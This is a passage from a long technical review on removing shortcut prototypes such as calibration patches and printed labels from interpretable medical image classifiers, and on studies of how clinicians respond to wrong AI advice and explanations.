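Nauta and colleagues tested deleting prototypes from their PIP-Net model for ISIC, the collection of skin lesion photographs in which only benign images contain coloured calibration patches. They used existing outlines of the patches to identify 43 prototypes that responded to them, counting a prototype if at least 20% of the places where the model detected it overlapped a patch. Without the outlines, a person could have sorted the prototypes by eye, since only a little over a hundred had non-zero weights.

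They then ran an insertion test, pasting coloured patches into photographs of malignant lesions. The share of malignant images that the model classified correctly fell from 67.0% to 9.1%. When they set the weights of the 43 prototypes to zero, without retraining, the share recovered to 65.7%.

| Test images | Correct, original model | Correct, patch prototypes switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
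| Malignant, coloured patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a coloured patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a coloured patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |

Nauta and colleagues list the malignant results under "specificity" and the benign ones under "sensitivity". This reverses medical usage, in which sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test detects. A reader who missed the reversal would think the coloured patches caused false alarms, when they caused missed cancers.

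The correction did not quite remove the effect of coloured patches, since pasting one in still lowered the corrected model's result on malignant images by 3.6 points, perhaps because some of the remaining prototypes also responded to it. The correction also affected images without a coloured patch, as the model classified more malignant images correctly and fewer benign ones. Rudin and colleagues predicted this kind of bias if most of the deleted prototypes counted towards "benign". The 20% criterion may explain why results on these images changed. A prototype could meet it and still respond to ordinary skin in most of the places where it appeared, so switching it off also removed some legitimate evidence.

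The skin model still worked because it could use other evidence. In benign images with a coloured patch, the average number of relevant prototypes fell from 13.6 to 2.6, but the remaining prototypes were almost always enough for a correct answer.

In the hip model, Nauta and colleagues switched off the 20 fracture prototypes that responded only to the emergency-room view of immobile patients. About half of the images with that view then scored zero for both classes, so the model gave no answer. For those images, the view had been its only evidence of a fracture. Giving no answer is safer than guessing, but these patients are especially likely to have a broken hip, and the model could no longer help with them.

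A ProtoPNet would not give this warning, because it always calculates a probability from the similarities that remain. In the earlier worked example, deleting the text prototype leaves 0.29 points for "malignant" and 0.69 for "benign", which gives a probability of malignancy of 0.40. A radiologist could not tell from that number that the model has lost most of its evidence for cancer.

### Switching off, then refitting

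Nauta and colleagues suggest refitting the last layer after switching prototypes off, but they did not try it. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar with scanned microscope slides, using one collection for detecting the spread of breast cancer and another for grading prostate cancer.

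Their system, ProtoMIL, gives explanations much like those of a part-prototype network, although it is not one. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that *Mammo-SAE* used to inspect a mammography model, learned 74 visual concepts from 7.7 million small pieces of the slides. The software shows each concept as the ten pieces that activate it most. A classifier adds up each concept's contribution across the slide.

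Sun and colleagues examined all 74 concepts and found five that represented artefacts. In the prostate model, three of the ten concepts that contributed most to the predictions showed blur or the border of the tissue and contained no diagnostic information. The researchers set the artefact concepts and other irrelevant ones to zero and retrained the classifier, so it could not learn to use them again.

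Removing the concepts barely changed performance. On the breast cancer slides, accuracy rose from 0.907 to 0.926 and AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.913. On the prostate slides, accuracy stayed at 0.916 and AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964. The classifier evidently did not need those concepts, but it may still have used artefacts. A pathologist judged that 75% of the breast cancer concepts and 86% of the prostate concepts captured a single pathology feature. The others may mix tissue with something else, possibly an artefact. Sun and colleagues did not add artefacts to slides to see whether the predictions changed.

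### Forbidden examples

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, which lets a person reject a prototype and then retrains the network to avoid it. The software shows the training images that best match each prototype. If the person marks a match as a shortcut, the software cuts out the area that contains 95% of the activation and adds it to a list of forbidden examples, for one class or for all of them. The person can also mark good matches for the network to keep.

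Retraining adds two terms to ProtoPNet's usual loss. The forgetting loss is the highest similarity between any of a class's prototypes and any forbidden example, averaged over the classes. Minimizing the remembering loss raises the lowest similarity between a class's prototypes and the good examples. Suppose a text prototype in the malignant class has a similarity of 3.0 to a forbidden label, and the lesion prototypes have similarities below 0.5. The forgetting loss for that class is 3.0, so this term pushes the text prototype away from the label without changing the lesion prototypes.

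Forbidding specific prototypes should suit printed text, because one forbidden label can represent thousands of near-identical ones. IAIA-BL's annotation loss instead requires someone to mark the relevant region on each image.

Bontempelli and colleagues compared ProtoPDebug and IAIA-BL on photographs of five bird species. They added a coloured square to the training photographs of three species and left the test photographs clean. With one forbidden example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares. IAIA-BL did not reach that level, even with a mask for every training image.

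Natural shortcuts were harder to remove. In a second experiment, the network had learned prototypes of sky and tree branches. After the researchers forbade the branches for one species, the network learned a prototype of a chain instead. The researchers accepted the prototypes after two rounds of correction. Average activation precision on the five corrected species rose from 0.68 to 0.88.

Their third experiment used chest X-rays and comes closest to the problem of text in mammograms. The network learned to recognise COVID-19 from 250 positive and 7,390 negative images. Earlier work had shown that models trained on these data relied on how the images were made and on annotations in them. Bontempelli and colleagues tested the network on images from two other collections, where correcting the prototypes raised its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of true cases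 that a model finds and the share of its positive answers that are correct.

The score doubled from a very low starting point. If Bontempelli and colleagues averaged F1 over the two classes, as they did for the birds, a model that called all 1,744 test images positive would score 0.26, and one that guessed by coin toss would score about 0.49. They also report that the uncorrected network diagnosed COVID-19 too often. The correction seems to have turned a nearly useless model into one slightly better than guessing.

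The experiment also provides little evidence about text in particular. The researchers gave feedback only on obvious faults, such as prototypes that showed arms, elbows or areas outside the body. They do not report whether any rejected prototypes showed text.

The researchers also had to switch off prototype projection, because it pulled prototypes back towards the shortcuts. This is a serious drawback for a method meant to improve explanations, because without projection the patch a user sees is only the training patch closest to the prototype, and may differ from it.

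### Replacing prototypes according to human ratings

*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2023) describes R3, a method that automates more of the work. People first rate activation maps on bird photographs from 1 to 5, mostly by how well the highlighted area covers the bird. Six online workers rated each of 700 maps. The researchers used 500 of the maps to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two maps people would prefer. It agreed with the human ranking in 90% of the test pairs.

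R3 then changes the ProtoPNet in three steps:

1. Reweighing shifts prototypes with low rewards towards training patches where their activation maps earn higher rewards.
2. Reselection replaces the prototypes that still score badly. The software draws random patches from training images of the same class until one earns a high enough reward.
3. Retraining adjusts the whole network to the new prototypes, using ProtoPNet's original loss.

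Reselection is needed because reweighing can only make small changes. If a prototype matches background, the patches nearest to it are also background, so reweighing has no better patch nearby to move it towards. A text prototype would probably have the same problem, since the nearest patches would be more text.

With reselection, every class keeps the same number of prototypes, as Rudin and colleagues asked, but reselection is not enough on its own. The table shows accuracy for networks with ten prototypes per class before the changes, after the first two steps and after retraining. Activation precision here also accounts for how strongly each pixel is activated.

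| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, new prototypes only | Accuracy, retrained | Activation precision, original | Activation precision, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% | 63.1% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% | 71.5% | 83.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 54.7% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 89.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |

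Replacing the prototypes without retraining lowered each network's performance by 17 to 27 percentage points, because the features and last-layer weights still suited the old prototypes. Retraining then raised four of the five networks above their original performance. Activation precision stayed high after retraining, even though retraining uses the same loss that produced the unwanted prototypes and could have brought them back.

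Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that removing shortcuts improves accuracy. That is possible, but the networks also received more training, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. The researchers also did not change the backgrounds of the test photographs, so the gain in accuracy does not show that the networks relied less on background.

Ratings would be harder to collect for mammograms than for bird photos, because only someone trained to read mammograms can judge whether a map covers a suspicious margin. Printed text is an exception, because a layperson can recognise letters. Li and colleagues also warn that a reward model may penalise features that look odd to people but help prediction.

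### Choosing among equally good models

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, including Rudin, Chen and Barnett, returned to the problem in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025). A Rashomon set is all the models of a given type that fit the training data almost equally well. If it contains a model that doesn't use the unwanted prototype, the developer can switch to that model without retraining.

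Searching every possible ProtoPNet would be impossible, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the features and prototypes of one trained network fixed and varies only the last-layer weights. Each prototype can count only towards its own class. With these restrictions, standard optimisation can find the weights w* that minimise the training loss. For other weights w close to w*,

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

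The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. Most of the experiments allowed a loss up to 10% above the minimum. The weights within this limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each prototype.

Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero. The points where that weight is zero form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat sheet. If the hyperplane cuts through the ellipsoid, their intersection is a smaller ellipsoid of models without the prototype, and the user can then remove another prototype in the same way. If the hyperplane does not intersect the ellipsoid, the software reports that it cannot remove the prototype within the limit.

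Suppose a model has a text prototype with a best weight of 2 and a lesion prototype with a best weight of 1. The minimum loss is 0.30 and the highest loss allowed is 0.33. The diagonal entries of H are 0.020 and the other entries are 0.012. Setting the text weight to zero and leaving the lesion weight at 1 raises the loss to 0.34, which is over the limit. But if the lesion weight also rises to 2.2, the loss is about 0.326, so the software can remove the text prototype.

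The off-diagonal entries determine how well one prototype can replace another. They are larger when both prototypes strongly match the same images. If they were 0.004 in this example, the loss without the text prototype would be at least 0.338, and the software would not remove it.

### Speed and the user study

Donnelly and colleagues tried Proto-RSet with six types of network on photographs of birds, cars and dogs. Calculating the ellipsoid always took less than 20 minutes, and removing a prototype never took more than a few seconds. They removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each model, and test accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

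They compared this with four alternatives: setting the weights to zero, refitting the last layer with a penalty on the unwanted weights, fixing those weights at zero and refitting the others, and ProtoPDebug. The penalty sometimes left substantial weights on prototypes it was meant to remove. According to the researchers, only fixing the weights at zero and refitting the others also preserved accuracy, but it was much slower. That method is much simpler, though, and may work nearly as well for developers who can accept the longer running time.

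In a user study, researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They trained a ProtoPNet on these photographs and asked people recruited online to remove the prototypes that showed squares. The researchers considered 27 of the 1,509 prototypes to be clear cases.

Fifty-one people completed the task. The researchers rejected 20 for finding too few of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. The remaining 31 removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes. The researchers then applied each person's choices with Proto-RSet and three of the four alternatives, leaving out the method that fixes the unwanted weights at zero and refits the others. The ± values are standard deviations.

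| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Last layer refitted with a penalty | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times faster than ProtoPDebug and far more predictable. It was only four times faster than refitting with a penalty, which gave nearly the same accuracy.

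The validation photographs contained no squares, so accuracy on them also measured how well the models recognised birds without the shortcut. Proto-RSet did not improve this accuracy. It stopped the unwanted prototypes from adding to the score, but the network could not learn anything new about birds because its features and other prototypes stayed the same. Nauta and colleagues had pasted coloured patches into test photographs to see whether the predictions still changed, but Donnelly and colleagues did not run this test with their squares.

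### A prototype that the software would not remove

Donnelly and colleagues also applied Proto-RSet to a skin cancer model with seven types of lesion and 21 prototypes. They identified ten prototypes that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype, and removed nine of them. Test accuracy changed from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software did not let them remove the tenth. When they deleted it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

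The warning was right that accuracy would fall, but it didn't show why the prototype mattered. A prototype that misses the lesion may be essential because the model depends on a shortcut. In that case, the lower accuracy may be closer to what the model can achieve without the shortcut. A mammography developer who got this warning about a text prototype would have reason to investigate the model further, but the warning would be a poor argument for keeping the prototype.

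The researchers got around the refusal by adding 25 random patches from the training images as prototypes. They then removed the nine that showed mainly background, along with all ten original targets. The final model had 27 prototypes and the same test accuracy as the original. This is the closest anyone has come to the replacement that Rudin and colleagues described. The features did not have to be retrained, but someone still had to inspect the new prototypes. On whole mammograms, many random patches would show black background, and some would show labels.

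### Weight that passes to another text prototype

Proto-RSet guarantees that a removed prototype has a weight of exactly zero and, as far as the approximation holds, that the training loss stays below the limit. Donnelly and colleagues say that the performance guarantee applies to the training set. If images of cancers in that set have more printed labels than other images, a model that uses the labels will have a lower training loss than one that ignores them, so models that keep the shortcut can meet the limit more easily.

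Suppose a network has two malignant text prototypes, each with a weight of 1 and a similarity of 3.04 to the label on a new mammogram. Together they add 6.08 points. If the user removes one and the software doubles the weight of the other, the label still adds 6.08 points, so the prediction does not change even though the software removed the prototype as requested.

Shifts of this size do happen. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one bird prototype, the weight of another roughly doubled. In a second example, removing a prototype raised another's weight from 5.0 to 9.0. Both shifts were harmless, but if a model had two text prototypes, removing one would probably increase the weight of the other, because they match the same images. The user would have to find and remove every text prototype.

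The researchers inspected the models produced from the choices of one participant who had found all 27 clear cases. Even so, seven prototypes that focused on squares remained after Proto-RSet, and 21 after ProtoPDebug. Proto-RSet would have removed the seven if the participant had selected them, whereas ProtoPDebug does not guarantee that selected prototypes will be removed.

Donnelly and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem with training loss. In the user study, they raised the limit on loss from 10% to 20% above the minimum because the squares made training loss a less reliable measure of performance. This admits more models that don't use the squares, but it does not exclude those that do. It might be better to calculate the loss on images without the shortcut, such as mammograms with the markings erased. A second text prototype would then have no text to match, so extra weight on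 it could not make up for removing the first.

Even that would not help if a prototype that displays breast tissue also encodes a nearby label, as the stop-sign prototypes encoded the yellow square. A user would have no reason to remove such a prototype. Proto-RSet keeps the features fixed, so the hidden information would stay in the model.

### Untested on text in mammograms

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on text in mammograms. The experiments used images of birds, cars, dogs, and skin lesions, hip and chest X-rays, and microscope slides.

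Prototypes may also be harder to remove from mammography models. The bird model in the user study had 1,509 prototypes, so many others could replace a deleted one, but IAIA-BL has only 11. With so few, Proto-RSet might often be unable to remove a prototype, and deleting even one could noticeably unbalance the classes.

Since no one has documented a text prototype in a mammography model, a researcher would probably have to create one. Adebayo and colleagues did something similar when they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of one class. The researcher could print a label on most of the cancer images in a training set, train a part-prototype network, and apply each removal method to the text prototypes that appear. Adding the same label to new mammograms would then show whether it still raised the cancer score.

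## How clinicians respond to wrong AI advice and explanations

When a mammography model is in use, a text prototype's effect on patients depends on what the radiologist does with the model's output. In the earlier worked example, the model gave a smooth lump a 0.93 probability of malignancy, almost entirely because of a printed label. A radiologist might follow that score because the patch and its high similarity look like evidence, and someone with many mammograms to read may not check what the patch shows. A woman with a harmless lump would then come back for tests she did not need.

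The radiologist could also make the opposite mistake of noticing the print and dismissing a correct score. If the lump in that example had closely matched the malignant lesion prototype (d = 0.1) and only loosely matched the benign one (d = 3), the probability would be 0.99 with the label and 0.91 without it. More than half of the malignant points would still come from print, so the explanation would look absurd even though the lump alone justified the warning.

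In a hidden failure, the radiologist has no fault to notice, and the plausible patch of tissue could make the wrong score more convincing.

Researchers have tested whether clinicians follow wrong advice, including when a heatmap showed the model's mistake and when a convincing example image accompanied the advice. They know much less about how often clinicians reject correct advice because its explanation looks faulty. None of the experiments below used a text prototype.

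### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it among 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image they saw a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

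| Radiologists | Number | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, miscategorized more than half of the mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. A text prototype that counts towards "malignant" would produce errors that are too high.

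The gap between the last two columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of right ones. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how the same people would rate the same images without AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 scans of brain arteries for aneurysms (bulges in the artery wall), once with AI and once without. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group's 30 readings probably came from three people reading ten scans each, so this is weak evidence that experience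 fully protects readers, especially as Dratsch and colleagues found that it did not.

Another way to measure automation bias is to count only answers that match the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast images, uses this measure. This measure excludes unrelated errors but still counts trainees as biased if they would have made the same mistake without the AI.

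RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiology society whose journal published the mammography experiment, lists possible safeguards, such as showing the probability of each output so that users can see how confident the system is. This would work badly against a text prototype, because the same label would make the score both wrong and confident.

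The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could also turn on a heatmap. They evidently still followed wrong suggestions, but the experiment did not compare readers with and without the heatmap.

### Heatmaps that gave away the mistake

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes an experiment that did make this comparison. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely each of several patients with acute respiratory failure was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians used real case details that included a chest X-ray.

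Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray. For the age-biased model, the heatmap could highlight areas of low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia.

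Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table adds the changes that Jabbour and colleagues measured to that baseline.

| Model | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). An improvement of 7.2 points would have recovered almost two-thirds of the lost accuracy, so the experiment does not rule out a useful effect. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on clinicians to catch a faulty model from its heatmaps.

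This is the closest anyone has come to testing a visible text prototype. The clinicians could see the clue in the heatmap, but most of the harm remained. To see what was wrong, they had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, realise that the bone looked thin, and connect this with age. A patch of printed letters should be easier to recognise, because letters on a mammogram are obviously not breast tissue.

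Recognising the letters may still not be enough, because a radiologist who has never heard of shortcuts might take them for a display error and keep trusting the score. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased. Even a warning was often not enough in the dog-breed experiment of Adebayo and colleagues.

### A convincing example of the wrong disease

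A 2022 online experiment in the United States came close to reproducing a hidden failure, using chest X-rays. The 220 participating physicians included 132 radiologists, and the rest specialized in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight cases with advice from a fictitious AI system, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

The physicians saw one of two types of explanation, chosen at random. One was a box around the relevant part of the X-ray. The other was a typical X-ray of the disease that the system suggested, with a note that the system had found the two images similar. The second type resembles a prototype explanation, but it compared whole images, and its examples were chosen by radiologists on the research team rather than learned by a network.

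| Explanation | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 45 of 191 (23.6%) |
| Typical example | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

When the advice was wrong, the example was a real X-ray of the wrong disease. A physician looking at a collapsed lung might see a typical case of pneumonia beside it. A careful reader could have used the difference between the two images to reject the advice, but about three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The small advantage of examples over boxes could easily be due to chance.

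The results varied much more between cases than between explanations. Among physicians who saw examples, 14 of 24 rejected a wrong diagnosis of congested lung veins and correctly diagnosed pneumonia. But only 2 of 31 found a rib fracture when the advice incorrectly labeled it a nodule. The fracture case was hard anyway, since fewer than half of the physicians who saw examples diagnosed it correctly even with correct advice.

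All the advice in this experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a convincing example makes wrong advice more persuasive than a score alone would. This possible effect is the main worry about a tissue patch that hides a text label.

### Setting aside correct advice

The same experiment provides some evidence about the opposite mistake. When the advice was right, physicians who saw examples were correct 7.5 percentage points less often than those who saw boxes. They also spent about four seconds longer on the advice and were slower to adopt it. If these averages held in general, examples would lead to more correct diagnoses than boxes only when the advice was wrong more than 75% of the time.

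The difference may arise because a box shows physicians where to look, while an example requires them to find the matching area themselves. It does not mean that the physicians saw something wrong with the examples.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a real part-prototype network. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images in each of three stages: unaided, with the network's estimate, and with the estimate plus a prototype explanation made up of images and heatmaps.

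| Stage | Average error (days) | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 23.5 | 3.18 |
| With the network's estimate | 15.7 | 3.33 |
| With estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 3.39 |

The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident, but the further drop in error was not statistically significant. Practice could explain some of that drop, since everyone saw the explanations last.

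The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates. Nicolson and colleagues checked whether each clinician relied on the network when its estimate was better than their own and ignored it when it was worse. The clinicians did so 69.2% of the time with explanations and 65.8% without them, a difference that was not significant. They ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they relied on a worse one.

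Individual clinicians varied widely around the averages. After the explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. One participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit, but those who said they found the explanations helpful tended to improve.

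Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians lost trust because the explanations did not match how they judge age themselves. A text prototype would be a much more obvious mismatch, so it could make clinicians distrust a model that is usually right. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of scans used to determine how far a cancer has spread, interviewed radiologists also described losing confidence in the system when an explanation exposed an error. This is a sensible reaction to a faulty system, but it is unclear from the interviews whether the radiologists then rejected correct results too.

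### Evidence that explanations help

The most favourable result for prototypes comes from EEG, the recording of electrical activity in the brain. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a prototype model that sorts recordings from intensive-care patients into six types, including seizures. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. One group had the model's help the first time and the other the second time, so practice should not favour either condition. Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it, and every participant did better with the model.

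The participants took about 32 seconds per recording with the model's help and 25 without it, which suggests that they did not simply click on its answer. All seven who completed a survey afterwards said they would recommend the system to medical professionals learning to identify the patterns.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the prototypes, because nobody saw the bar chart of the model's predictions without a similar prototype recording beside it. Nicolson and colleagues showed participants the predictions before the explanations, and about 85% of the total reduction in error came before the explanations appeared.

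The EEG recordings were also ones on which experts strongly agreed. The model was probably right about most of them, so the participants had little opportunity to be misled. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician still has to infer which qualities made two recordings similar. A radiologist would face the same problem with a patch that contained both tissue and part of a label.

Studies of other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, counts 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two, though this count weights small and large studies equally. The review also mentions two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained wrong advice, which is the effect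 one would hope for from a visible text prototype.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, then to 88.5% with a saliency map added. The second increase was not statistically significant, which fits what Nicolson and colleagues found with prototypes.

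*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. When advice is always right, any explanation that makes it more persuasive will improve results. Such a study can show that explanations help clinicians accept good advice, but not whether they would help clinicians spot a diagnosis based on a printed label.

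### Experimental errors and errors from text labels

The experimenters chose how often the advice was wrong. It was wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the mammography experiment, 25% of the time in the chest X-ray experiment, and in half of the AI-assisted cases for Jabbour and colleagues if every case with a biased model counts as wrong. Clinicians who see frequent errors have more chances to become suspicious than those whose system rarely fails, so automation bias could be stronger in practice than in these experiments. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that Dratsch and colleagues measured reactions to a simulated system. Radiologists might take more care with real patients.

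A text prototype's errors would also follow a more regular pattern. The wrong suggestions in these experiments mostly had no common cause that a reader could discover, whereas a model that responds to one clinic's labels would repeatedly give high scores to that clinic's images. A radiologist who worked with those images every day might learn to discount the scores, but one who saw them only occasionally probably wouldn't. Readers have little time to discover such a pattern in an experiment with eight cases, or even 50.

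Cancer is also much more common in experiments than in screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms showed cancer within two years, compared with 0.9% in Tsue and colleagues' US screening data. Radiologists may accept a high AI score more readily when they expect cancer in half of exams than when they expect it in fewer than one in a hundred.

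In other respects, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study was closer to practice. They used a commercial AI system, and two radiologists read each exam and discussed doubtful cases, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. Double reading could catch a mistake caused by a text label, but if both radiologists see the same wrong score, their errors are no longer independent.

The readers' experience matters too. Of the 220 physicians in the chest X-ray experiment, 166 were residents, doctors still in specialist training. The EEG participants were not experts, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that sonographers do not normally estimate a fetus's age by eye. People doing an unfamiliar task have more reason to defer to a machine than a breast radiologist reading a mammogram. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study are a closer match, but there were only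 five.

### No reader study of text prototypes

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have shown clinicians a text prototype on any medical image, including mammograms. Reader studies of any kind of mammography explanation are hard to find. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026), a review of research published up to January 2026, included 14 studies. Six used models designed to be interpretable, a category that includes prototype networks. None of the 14 tested how explanations affected readers or their work. The review excluded conference papers, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work, so it may have missed relevant studies.

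*Human-aligned Deep Learning* asked an experienced radiologist to comment on ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses. One person's opinion can help a developer, but it does not show whether the explanations change diagnoses. The volunteers who removed coloured squares in the Proto-RSet study were not clinicians, and they knew what they were looking for.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) describes a study design in which subject experts and non-experts see explanations from hypothetical models and decide whether to recommend each model. The explanations vary in whether they accurately reflect the model's behaviour and whether they agree with what people already know about the subject. Researchers could adapt this design to mammography by comparing a visible text prototype, which would be accurate but conflict with medical knowledge, with a tissue patch that hides a label's influence, which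 would be inaccurate but agree with that knowledge.

For mammography, the researchers would also need to record each radiologist's diagnosis with and without the model, because a radiologist who refuses to recommend a model may still be swayed by its score.

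## Checks to run before a model is used on patients

A hospital or developer can look for text prototypes and the shortcuts behind them in four steps before anyone relies on the model's scores. Each step guides the next. For example, a reviewer can count the markings in the data to learn what to look for among the prototypes, then use the prototypes to choose which markings to erase or add in a test.

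| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count the markings by diagnosis, hospital, scanner and year | Labels that are more common on cancer images | Whether the model uses them |
| Inspect the prototypes and their matches | Prototypes that visibly match text | Labels that affect a match from outside the displayed patch |
| Erase and add markings | Reliance on a known marking, whatever the prototypes show | Clues that nobody thought to test |
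| Compare subgroups and outside hospitals | Errors from any cause, including unknown clues | The cause of the errors |

A hypothetical example shows how the steps fit together. A team trained a part-prototype network on 20,000 mammograms, one per woman, from two hospitals, North and South. Of these mammograms, 1,000 show cancer. The network has ten prototypes for each class. A third hospital, West, wants to use it for screening.

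### Finding and counting the markings

A reviewer cannot rely on the file header field meant to record whether the pixels contain text. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* describes this field as routinely inaccurate. The researchers also found text-recognition software too unreliable to use without checking, so they looked through every image themselves and covered the text on 97 of them with black boxes.

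More recent software still makes mistakes. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which ten teams removed invented patient details from medical images. Only 15 of the scored tasks involved text in the pixels. Four teams completed all 15, while one made errors on 12. The team with the best overall score, 99.93%, made errors on 11, which hardly affected its result because the contest scored more than 580,000 tasks, nearly all of them in the header. Six teams also altered images they should have left alone. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that 15 tasks are too few to rank the tools, but the errors are a good reason to check a tool's output.

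The contest also rewarded teams for hiding only text that identifies a patient, but a reviewer looking for shortcuts needs a tool that finds all text, including view markers and clinic codes.

*Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* warns that people can easily overlook a faint date or time on a chest X-ray, and that rules based on fixed positions can fail because manufacturers put text in different places. It therefore makes sense to run a text detector on every image and have a person inspect a random sample.

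The size of the sample depends on how rare a marking the reviewer wants to find. If a marking appears on a share p of the images, the chance that n randomly chosen images all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a marking on 1% of images, the reviewer needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

If a marking appears on 1% of images, inspecting 299 images gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The images should come from different women, because images from one exam usually have the same labels.

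A single sample of 299 images may still include too few cancers. If 5% of the images show cancer, the sample will contain about 15 of them. A marking that appears on 10% of cancer images and no others would be on 0.5% of all images, and the reviewer would miss it 22% of the time. Inspecting 299 images for each diagnosis at each hospital avoids this problem.

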